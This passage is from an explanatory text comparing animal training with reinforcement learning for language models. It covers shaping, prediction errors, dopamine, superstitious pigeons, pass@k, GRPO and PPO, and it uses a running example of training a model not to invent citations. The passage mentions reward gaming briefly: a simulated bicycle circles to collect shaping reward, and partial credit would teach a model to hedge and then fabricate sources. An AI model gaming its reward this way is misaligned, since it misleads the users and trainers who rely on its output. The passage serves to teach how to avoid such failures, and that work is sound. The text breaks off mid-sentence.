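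Trainers use a click because food arrives too slowly. Pryor and Chase cite an experiment in which a half-second delay between response and reward prevented most or all learning. If a rat touches the lever and then turns its head away before the food arrives, the food rewards the turn. A click during the touch marks the right movement. In maze experiments, almost any brief, noticeable event right after a rat chose an alley, such as a noise, a light or being picked up, let it learn despite a delay before the food.

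### Rewarding novelty

Shaping requires a trainer who knows what the finished behaviour should look like. In the 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park in Hawaii used reward to get behaviours that nobody had specified in advance. To show audiences how training begins, they rewarded some new behaviour of Malia, a rough-toothed dolphin, at each of four daily shows. Malia then began offering new behaviours unprompted. She coasted across the tank on her back with her tail in the air, swam in corkscrews, and drew lines in the silt with her dorsal fin.

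Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly tried to repeat this deliberately with Hou, a young and inexperienced female, and published the result in 1969 as a study of "the creative porpoise". The trainer blew a whistle during any movement that was not part of normal swimming and then gave Hou a fish. They planned to reward a new kind of movement in each session, but this went badly for two weeks. When the trainer stopped rewarding one leap, Hou repeated a circuit of leaping, rolling over and circling 25 times in twelve and a half minutes, then stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool. The trainers sometimes had to go back to rewarding old movements to keep her going.

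On the sixteenth day Hou became extremely active. She did a mid-air flip 44 times, along with three other movements the trainers had never seen her do, including an upside-down tail slap. She kept producing new movements, and after about thirty sessions they had become too complicated for the observers to describe or tell apart.

The usual reading of the 1969 porpoise study is that trainers can reward novelty itself, so that an animal learns to do something it has not done before. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, argues that the original report leaves this conclusion doubtful. Another possible explanation is that the trainers stopped rewarding an old movement each time they moved on, which alone makes behaviour more varied. The study can't separate the two causes because it had one animal, a plan that the trainers could not keep to, and no comparison dolphin that got fish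 regardless of novelty. Hou's movements also stayed within the normal range of her species, although Malia's did not.

Later work makes the general idea more credible. Pryor and Chase describe budgerigars that earned food only for a call that differed enough from up to three of their previous calls. The birds modified and recombined their calls, except for one, which met the requirement by pecking the wall. A later study of bottlenose dolphins, *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins*, reports that trainers have taught animals of many species to be "creative" on request. Whatever the mechanism, animals trained this way produce more behaviours that could be rewarded.

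The nearest equivalent for a language model is a bonus for entropy, meaning how unpredictable its choice of the next token is. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reward training on maths gradually removed rare uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a different line of reasoning. Adding an entropy bonus promoted irrelevant words, such as "cost" and "fine", instead of protecting these, and performance collapsed sooner than it did without the bonus.

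Among the words a model rarely chooses, useful ones tend to be slightly more probable than irrelevant ones. Their remedy therefore ignores the least probable words and makes training less likely to eliminate the other rare ones. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way stayed stable for 3,000 steps. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17 percent on five maths tests, 2.66 points higher than with earlier methods. For both dolphins and models, variety is useful only if some of it is close to what the trainer wants.

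### Getting a model to start

Demonstrations are the most direct way to raise a model's starting rate of the wanted behaviour. In the 1990s, Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* argued for using them with robots and other controllers, because people rarely learn a task from nothing, and instructions or examples give a learner an initial bias and some idea of strategy. If a few hundred written examples raise the rate of honest answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, then 81 percent of batches of 16 will contain at least one honest answer, which reward can then reinforce. Yue and colleagues note that open projects in coding and visual reasoning usually start from models that have already learned to follow instructions, because reward training applied directly to a base model is unstable in those areas and achieves little.

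Another option is to begin with easier tasks. For citations, the trainer could start with requests where the lack of a source is obvious, such as a request for a peer-reviewed paper about something that happened this morning. The model may admit fairly often that it has no source for these. After training on them, the trainer mixes in harder requests. This works only if the habit carries over from easy requests to hard ones, so the trainer should check that the model admits the lack of a source more often on the hard requests than it did before.

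Partial credit changes the scoring instead of the tasks. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions about genome editing. They gave 1 point for an answer in the required format and 2 more for the right option, so a model that can't yet answer the questions can still get a point for the format.

For citations, the trainer might give 0.3 points to an answer that expresses doubt about a source before inventing it. Suppose that 1 answer in 10 does this at the start and 1 in 10,000 is fully honest. The model then gets 300 times as much total reward from hedged inventions as from honest answers, so it will learn to hedge and invent. That could be a useful stage if a model that expresses doubt is more likely to go on to admit that it has no source. But the trainer would then have to withdraw the 0.3 points, just as Skinner's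 trainer stops rewarding a turn of the head once the rat approaches the lever. Otherwise the trainer keeps rewarding invented sources.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Partial credit can even make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program had to balance and steer at once, and would have fallen too often to earn much reward for arriving, so they rewarded it for driving towards the goal. They did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

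The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to a line of positions with a goal at one end. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back together lose 2 points, so the learner has no reason to go back and forth. If every step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a forward step scores +2 and a backward step −1. The pair then earns 1 point, and the learner can repeat it forever.

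The trainer can fix this by subtracting as much reward for lost progress as the bonus adds for the same gain. If the positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, rising towards the goal, and the trainer adds the change in potential to the rider's reward for each move, a forward step still scores +2, but a backward step now scores −4. The two steps total −2, just as they did before the trainer added any bonus.

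Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let Φ(s) be any number that the trainer attaches to a situation s as an estimate of how promising it is. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a path of three moves, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, the discounted bonuses are

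[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a path of T moves, the remainder is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the trainer sets the potential of the final situation to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. On a path that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0 as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

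Every path from the same starting point gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which path is best. The same holds from any point along the way, since the trainer could have started there. If Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, the bonus changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the actions keep their order. Klassen adds that this is true of every policy, not only the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

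Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the trainer knows more about the environment, any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy earn the most reward in some environment. The bonus for riding towards the goal was one of these other changes.

The theorem guarantees that the bonus does not change which behaviour is best, but how quickly the learner finds that behaviour depends on the potential. The ideal Φ(s) would be the best total reward obtainable from s, but a trainer who knew that would have nearly solved the problem already, so a rough estimate is used instead. For a robot crossing a grid in which about one move in five goes astray, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*,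 that for a common family of learning methods such a bonus has exactly the same effect as starting the learner with better estimates of value.

Because of this cancellation, this kind of bonus cannot help a language model if the training method compares complete answers by their total scores. Suppose the trainer assigns each partial answer a potential that rises when the model writes that it could not verify a source and returns to 0 at the end. Every complete answer to a given request then gets the same total bonus, so the bonus does not affect the comparison. It can help only if the method gives separate credit to the steps within an answer. With whole-answer scores, partial credit can have an effect only if it breaks the conditions of the theorem, and the trainer then has to watch for circling.

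### New abilities or a better choice among old ones

Shaping suggests that reward can create new behaviour even if it acts only on what the system already does. A shaped rat ends up with a behaviour that it would practically never have produced untrained. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reward training does the same for language models. Some hold that it makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, while others hold that it can lead to solutions the model could not produce before.

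Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for selection. They compared models before and after reward training, testing Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six sets of maths problems. They also tested other models on coding and on problems with pictures. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved clearly more problems, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models caught up and usually solved more. On Minerva, one of the maths sets, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained one did.

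They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
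| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's success rate on single attempts improved greatly, while the share of problems it could solve at all slowly fell. Most of the decline on new problems came late, between steps 150 and 450, when the single-attempt success rate rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. Part of the decline may therefore come from training too long on too few problems.

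A large k gives a model many chances to reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that the untrained model rarely got right, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On a 2024 competition paper with 30 problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 and the trained one solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. But in one range of coding problems, where the untrained model solved 23 and the trained model 20, the trained model solved one that the untrained model had missed.

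In a further test, the untrained model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the solutions it was itself most likely to write. This is the most direct evidence that the untrained model could already produce these solutions, though it comes from only two problems.

Yue and colleagues' own figures don't fully support their summary that base models overtake trained ones across the board. They compared six training methods on the same model. On a widely used maths test, all six trained versions were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts, scoring 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. On the 821 new competition problems, three of the six were ahead, by at most 0.6 points. Differences this small mean little either way. They are consistent with reward training hardly extending the range of problems the model can solve, but not with it always shrinking that range.

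Yue and colleagues contrast language models with game-playing programs, which began with random moves and discovered strategies of their own. There are far more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a language model that wrote at random would almost never earn a reward. Its earlier training lets it produce attempts worth scoring, but also determines which attempts it makes. Solutions very different from its usual output hardly ever come up, and most unusual attempts are nonsense and score 0. Training on demonstrations doesn't have this limit. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written solutions of DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, and it beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

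Liu, Diao and colleagues reported the opposite for reward training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. The outcome may differ from the one in the table because this run was longer and used more varied tasks. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions, so it produced a richer range of attempts to reward.

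Yin and colleagues found mixed results on their genome-editing questions. The trained 7-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model as k rose, while the curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter models crossed. They suggest that larger models can benefit more from reward training. But each question has five options, so 16 random guesses include the right one 97 percent of the time. At large k, the test therefore mostly measures whether a model spreads its guesses across the options.

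*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports the view that reward can create new abilities, and it proposes a mechanism much like shaping. Reward improves small steps that the model can already do some of the time, and the improved steps combine into solutions that the model could not produce before. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and its pass@1,024 is 0.1 percent. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, it solves the long problem 12 percent of the time.

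In that example, the two sides disagree more about what counts as "already there" than about the facts. A language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so enough attempts would eventually produce any solution. Yue and colleagues accept this, but answer that their untrained models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice. The claim that reward only selects therefore depends on how many attempts one counts. *ProRL* is open to the reverse objection, since failure in every attempt so far doesn't show that the next thousand would also fail.

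The estimate is also noisiest at the right-hand end of the curve, where the untrained models score higher. Yue and colleagues usually set the sample size n equal to the largest k they plotted, so at that k the estimate for each problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. On a set of 30 problems, one lucky solution moves the average score by more than 3 percentage points.

A high pass@k at large k means that further training could find the wanted behaviour and reward it, but it does not make a model useful. A user gets one answer and usually has no grader to pick the best of many, so pass@1 measures what the user will get. The citation model starts with 1 honest answer in 100, which gives it a pass@256 for honesty of 92 percent, but its pass@1 is 1 percent, too low to call the model honest.

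Evidence from inside the networks fits selection fairly well. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) traced which attention heads (the parts of a network that carry information between tokens) a small maths model used before and after training. Training on written solutions brought many new heads into use, most of which stayed. Reward training brought in few, and dropped them when they didn't raise the score. But the number of changed parts is a weak guide to what a model can do. In a related test on a 7-billion-parameter model, switching off heads that training had supposedly added for reasoning raised its score on one competition exam from 40 to 53 percent.

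A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still calls the question unresolved. The most recent attempt to resolve it, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), compares the rival explanations on hard competition problems by intervening in the base model of one reward-trained model. According to its subtitle, the training contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make". If so, both sides may be describing the same thing, because a solution can consist almost entirely of steps familiar to the base model and still depend on one choice it would almost never make.

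For a trainer, the dispute matters most when the starting model fails all of several hundred attempts. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect further reward training on the same problems to help. Demonstrations, or easier problems that require the missing steps, are more likely to work. The citation model needs neither, because it already gives 1 honest answer in 100.

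## How a score changes later behaviour

After the grader scores the model's honest answer, a learning rule turns the score into a change in behaviour. The main rules in psychology and machine learning compare the outcome with an expectation. An outcome better than expected strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and one that matches the expectation changes little.

### Learning from prediction errors

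*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* recounts how the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. This effect, called blocking, shows that an animal may not connect a cue with an outcome even when the two occur close together. When later experimenters changed the size or kind of the outcome as they added the second cue, the rats did learn about that cue.

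The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 expresses this as a formula. If V is how strongly a cue predicts an outcome, each trial changes it by

ΔV = α(λ − V_total)

where λ is the size of the outcome, V_total is the combined prediction from all the cues present, and α is a learning rate that depends on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a tone precedes food of size 1 and α is 0.2:

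- Trial 1: 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2, so V rises to 0.2
- Trial 2: 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, so V rises to 0.36
- Trial 3: 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.128, so V rises to 0.488

When V reaches 1, the error is 0, so a light added at that point gains 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0. This is called blocking. If the experimenter doubles the food when adding the light, the light gains 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2.

The model treats a trial as a single event, so it can't explain how an animal learns when to expect the food. In the 1980s Sutton and Barto extended it to moments within a trial with temporal-difference learning. Each situation s has a value V(s), the reward that the learner expects from there on. Lloyd and Dayan write the error, leaving out any discount for delay, as

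δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward received on the way from s to the next situation s′. The learner then adds αδ to V(s). Suppose a tone leads to a pause, the pause leads to food worth 1, and α is 0.5.

| Trial | Error between tone and pause | Error at the food | Value of the tone afterwards | Value of the pause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
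| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

When a tone is followed by a pause and then food, the tone gains value on the second trial because the pause has come to predict food. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that if value rises suddenly but predictably, the earlier situations were undervalued. The learner compares only neighbouring moments, but over many trials value spreads back to events long before the reward.

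This also explains why an animal trainer's click works. If the click has a value of 0.9 and the moment before it had a value of 0.1, the error at the click is +0.8. The animal gets that signal while it is still touching the lever, before any food arrives.

### Prediction errors and dopamine

In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that dopamine neurons in macaques behaved much like the prediction error δ. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, didn't change when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive. Recordings alone can't show that the signal causes learning, so Steinberg and colleagues later stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment. The rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

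Researchers dispute how much this explains. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) found in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* that the signal followed reward prediction error mainly in the striatum. In the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, it depended more on how intense the stimulus was.

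*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) presents a more basic challenge. Mice in the study learned that a quarter-second tone predicted sugar water. They needed an average of 94 trials when trials were 60 seconds apart, but only 8.8 when trials were 600 seconds apart. The total training time was about the same, so fitting in ten times as many trials did not make the mice learn any sooner.

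A prediction-error model can reproduce these results with a larger learning rate α for widely spaced trials, but it doesn't explain why α should grow in proportion to the spacing. Burke and colleagues prefer a retrospective account, in which each reward triggers a search for the cues that came before it. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened a cue's effect more when no other cue signalled them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the retrospective account by suggesting that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent. This would protect the original association, though it remains unclear which account is right.

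There is no similar doubt about a language model, because the trainer chooses the learning rule and sets α directly. The time between attempts makes no difference.

### From a score to a change in the weights

The simplest rule for changing a policy directly is REINFORCE, and Lambert derives it in full. Let θ stand for all the model's weights and r(a) for the score of answer a. For one request, the model's average score is

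J = Σ π(a) r(a)

with the sum running over every possible answer. The trainer needs the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest, called the gradient and written ∇J.

1. The grader's scores don't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change: ∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a).
2. By the chain rule, ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a). Therefore ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a).
3. Substituting this gives ∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a).

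Nobody could list every possible answer, so the first sum is useless in practice. But the last one weights each answer by the probability that the model writes it, which makes it an average over the model's own answers, and the trainer can estimate that by sampling. After each sampled answer, the update is

θ ← θ + α r ∇log π(a)

The trainer raises the log-probability of an attempt in proportion to its score. That log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the attempt's tokens, so the update applies to all of them. Lambert's derivation also covers attempts in which the model acts on its surroundings, for example by searching a catalogue. The catalogue's responses don't depend on θ, so their probabilities drop out of the gradient, and the trainer doesn't need to know how the catalogue works.

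For the citation problem, suppose a single weight θ sets the probability of admitting rather than inventing, π(admit) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). A probability of 0.01 corresponds to θ = −4.595. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.99 for an admission and −0.01 for an invention. If α is 1 and an admission scores 1, a single admission raises θ to −3.605 and the probability of admitting from 1 percent to 2.6 percent. An invention scores 0 and leaves θ unchanged. At the starting probability, the average change in θ per attempt is therefore 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

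### Subtracting a baseline

Now suppose the grader is a reward model, whose scores have no natural zero, and it gives 11 for an admission and 10 for an invention. The average push is still 0.01 × 0.99 × 11 − 0.99 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.0099. But individual pushes are +10.89 for an admission and −0.1 for an invention, and their standard deviation is about 11 times as large as before. In a batch of 16, there is an 85 percent chance of no admissions, in which case every update makes inventing more likely.

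Subtracting a baseline b from every score fixes this. In the case above, if b is the average score, 10.01, an admission counts as +0.99 and an invention as −0.01, and the noise drops back to its earlier level.

Subtracting a baseline b from the score doesn't change the average direction of the update, provided that b doesn't depend on the answer. The baseline adds −b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) to the average gradient, which equals −b Σ ∇π(a). This is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is 0. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an attempt scored than was expected in that situation. The advantage has the same form as the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner model.

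The trainer can estimate the expected score in two main ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second large network, the value model, to predict the score from each point in an answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, has the model answer the same request several times and uses the average score. GRPO avoids the memory and work needed to train a value model, but requires more answers per request.

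### Comparing answers in a group

Take a group of 16 answers to one request, with one admission scoring 1 and 15 inventions scoring 0. The mean is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.242. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

- Admission: (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ +3.87
- Each invention: (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ −0.26

The 15 small negative advantages cancel the large positive one. With 8 admissions and 8 inventions, each admission would get +1 and each invention −1. With 15 admissions and one invention, each admission would get +0.26 and the invention −3.87.

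When all 16 answers score the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, however good or bad the answers were. This happens in 85 percent of groups both at the starting rate of 1 admission in 100 and at the target of 99 in 100. Samples are therefore most useful midway through training on this request, and progress slows towards the end.

Dividing by the standard deviation is the more debatable part. It multiplies the scores in the group with one admission by about 4.1 and those in an evenly split group by only 2, so requests that the model nearly always fails or nearly always gets right count for more. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove this bias. But Lambert points out that a single success on a hard problem may be just what the trainer wants to emphasise. That applies to the citation model described at the start.

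### Clipping and the variants in use in 2026

Writing answers is slow, so trainers commonly take between one and four update steps on each batch. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

and then maximises, for each token with advantage A,

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2. A token in the honest answer has a positive advantage, so updates raise its probability until it is 20 percent above the old value, and then its gradient becomes zero. A token in an invention gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. The minimum ensures that clipping applies only to changes in the wanted direction. If updates meant for other tokens have made the honest token less likely, the full push remains available to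 correct this.

Clipping limits how much the model changes on each batch, and GRPO usually includes it too. A separate penalty can limit how far the model moves from the starting model over all of training.

The limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 1.08, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. If the choice between admitting and inventing depends on one token, raising that token's probability from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about 22 batches, with a 20 percent increase in each. Several newer methods loosen or replace this limit. The table includes the main ones that Lambert compares in his September 2026 edition.

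| Method | What it compares each score with | How it limits or weights the update |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Average of the other answers in the group | No clipping |
| PPO | A value model's estimate for each token | Clips each token's ratio |
| GRPO | Group average, divided by the standard deviation | Clips each token's ratio |
| Dr. GRPO | Group average, without the division | As GRPO, but divides by a fixed length |
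| DAPO | As GRPO | Higher upper limit, equal weight for every token in the batch |
| GSPO | As GRPO | Clips one ratio for the whole answer |
| CISPO | As GRPO | Limits the ratio's size but lets every token count |

GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 100-token answer doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, the answer's ratio is 2^(1/100), or about 1.007, which is within the limits. GRPO would clip that token, which might begin a new line of reasoning. Lambert notes that GSPO and CISPO came from organisations training large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts and have especially unstable token ratios. Verma credits GSPO with stopping the training collapses that token ratios cause in such models.

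These methods differ less than their names suggest. In a group of 16 answers, RLOO's advantage for each answer is 16/15 times Dr. GRPO's, and adjusting the learning rate can offset that. Lambert considers the training data more important than the choice of algorithm.

### Which part of the attempt earned the score

An outcome reward does not identify which actions led to the result, so the problem of credit assignment remains. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives the example of a cook who is told "great dinner!" but not which steps made it good. Methods without a value model, including GRPO, give every token in an answer the same advantage, however long the answer is.

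Comparing answers partly separates the words that led to success from those that merely appeared alongside them. Suppose that one of 16 answers succeeds, and that all 16 are equally long and begin with the same polite sentence. That sentence gets +3.87 once and −0.26 fifteen times, which adds up to zero. The words "I couldn't verify a source" occur only in the successful answer, so they get the full +3.87, but so does anything else found only there, such as an unusual greeting. Over many groups, the greeting should appear in failures about as often as chance predicts, so its gains and losses should roughly cancel. If it accompanies honesty more often than chance predicts, the model will learn it too.

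The problem grows with the length of the attempt. When a model takes 2,000 actions to complete a task, the final score reinforces all of them equally, including any mistakes the model later had to repair. PPO's value model assigns credit more finely by estimating the final score at each token. In one of Lambert's examples, the estimate rises from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last, and the final score is 0.73. The first token gets an advantage of 0.28 and the last gets 0, because the last estimate already matches the score. But the value model has to learn these estimates from the same final scores, and it assigns credit badly if its estimates are poor.

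A delay between a response and food makes it harder for an animal to learn which response produced the food, because whatever the animal does in the meantime is closer in time to the food. Temporal-difference models represent the effect of delay by discounting later rewards. If each second of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, food ten seconds away is worth about 35% as much as food now.

Taste is an exception, because rats can learn to avoid one even when illness follows after a long delay. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* discusses experiments in which Revusky and Garcia gave rats a novel taste and made them sick with radiation hours later. The rats learned to avoid the taste after one experience. The paper's explanation is that the delay matters only in proportion to the usual interval between such events, and a few hours is short for a rat that has gone months without nausea.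 Many psychologists instead think that rats inherit a readiness to connect tastes with illness. Under either explanation, no single length of delay rules out learning in every case.

### Superstition in pigeons

If reward strengthens whatever came just before it, an animal should sometimes learn behaviour that does nothing to produce the reward. Skinner tested this in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) by giving hungry pigeons access to food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side.

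Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. The bird happens to be turning when the food appears, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the food next appears. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. The loop should work best when the intervals between feedings are short, because a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a feeding. Skinner did find 15-second intervals much more effective than one-minute intervals. One bird learned to hop from its right foot to its left. After the food stopped, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly quit.

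Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study with closer observation. They fed four pigeons regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and an observer recorded what each bird was doing each second. The behaviour fell into two classes. Soon after food, the birds did things such as turning in circles, flapping their wings or moving along the wall, which Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities. As the next feeding approached, all four birds eventually settled on pecking, mostly at the wall around the food opening.

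The way the pecking developed is the strongest evidence against accidental reinforcement. During the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, so that was what they were most often doing when food arrived. By Skinner's account, food should have strengthened this behaviour. Instead, pecking suddenly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions and had not pecked in any earlier session, so food could not have been accidentally reinforcing its pecks.

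Pigeons eat by pecking, which suggests that the pecking was a Pavlovian response to the approach of food, with the passage of time as the cue. When Staddon and Simmelhag made food depend on pecking a key, the pattern hardly changed. But they thought the Pavlovian explanation was incomplete. It doesn't explain why the birds pecked at the wall, and one bird kept its head in the food opening for many sessions before a change of schedule led it to peck. They also suspected that Skinner had sometimes recorded interim activities, which could be more noticeable than the pecking.

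*Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) summarises nine further experiments by Timberlake and Lucas. Nearly all the birds turned away from the food hopper after eating and came back partway through the interval, but they then stepped, bobbed their heads and pressed against the wall instead of mainly pecking. They tended to do this even when being near the hopper in the last three seconds of the interval cancelled the food. Timberlake and Lucas interpreted the sequence as a compressed version of searching for food. In later work that fits this reading, chickens on similar schedules scratched and pecked at the floor, as wild chickens do when foraging.

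Skinner kept his view, and according to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he remained "quite sure" of his original observation and had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. The later studies confirm that feeding on a timer produces rituals, but they cast doubt on accidental reinforcement as the explanation. Pigeons trained to peck a key for food often nearly stopped when the food no longer depended on pecking, even though at first they must often have been pecking just before it came. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a study in which only 3 of 20 students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. In a language model, however, accidental reinforcement follows directly from the update rule, as with the unusual greeting.

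### Signs of a failing update

A rising average score is the usual sign that training works, but it can hide problems, and a flat average doesn't identify the cause. When every reward is zero, Verma recommends checking how much scores vary within each group of answers to the same request. A useful measure is the share of groups in which all the scores match. If they are all 0, the request is too hard or the grader is broken, and if they are all 1, the model has nothing left to learn from that request. DAPO uses dynamic sampling to replace such groups with others whose scores differ.

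In GRPO, a tiny difference in reward can be worse than no difference. If a reward model scores 16 nearly identical answers, giving 15 of them 0.70 and one 0.71, GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +3.87. It would get the same advantage if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If the 0.01 difference is noise, the model gets a full-sized update in a random direction.

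Another warning sign is that the model's attempts become too similar. Trainers track this with entropy, defined as −Σ p log p over the options. An even choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Some decline is normal as the model learns what scores well. It becomes a problem when the scores stop improving, because identical attempts get identical scores and the advantages fall to zero. Trainers need to read entropy alongside the score, because the citation model has the same entropy for this choice whether it invents 99 times in 100 or admits 99 times in 100. Entropy can also rise, and Verma describes runs in which it collapsed and then exploded.

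Answer length needs a similar check. If answers get longer because the model has learned to work through problems more carefully, accuracy should rise too. If it doesn't, the cause may be that standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its number of tokens, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long answers. A made-up answer with an advantage of −0.26 gets −0.0013 per token at 200 tokens but only −0.00026 at 1,000. Among good answers, the same division favours short ones. DAPO and Dr. GRPO change the division for this reason.

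A reward model can score an answer unpredictably if the length limit cuts it off, so Lambert advises scoring only completed answers and giving the others a fixed penalty.

The trainer should also compare the training score with accuracy on separate questions. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

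## Setting how far training may move the system

Clipping keeps the change from each batch small, but hundreds of small changes can add up to a large one. The trainer of the citation model wants a large change on requests for unverifiable sources and as little change as possible in the model's arithmetic and its French. Many trainers therefore measure how far the whole policy has moved from the starting model and lower the reward as that distance grows. Animal trainers can't do this, because nobody can write down a rat's starting probabilities for everything it might do.

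### Measuring the distance

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, then for a given request

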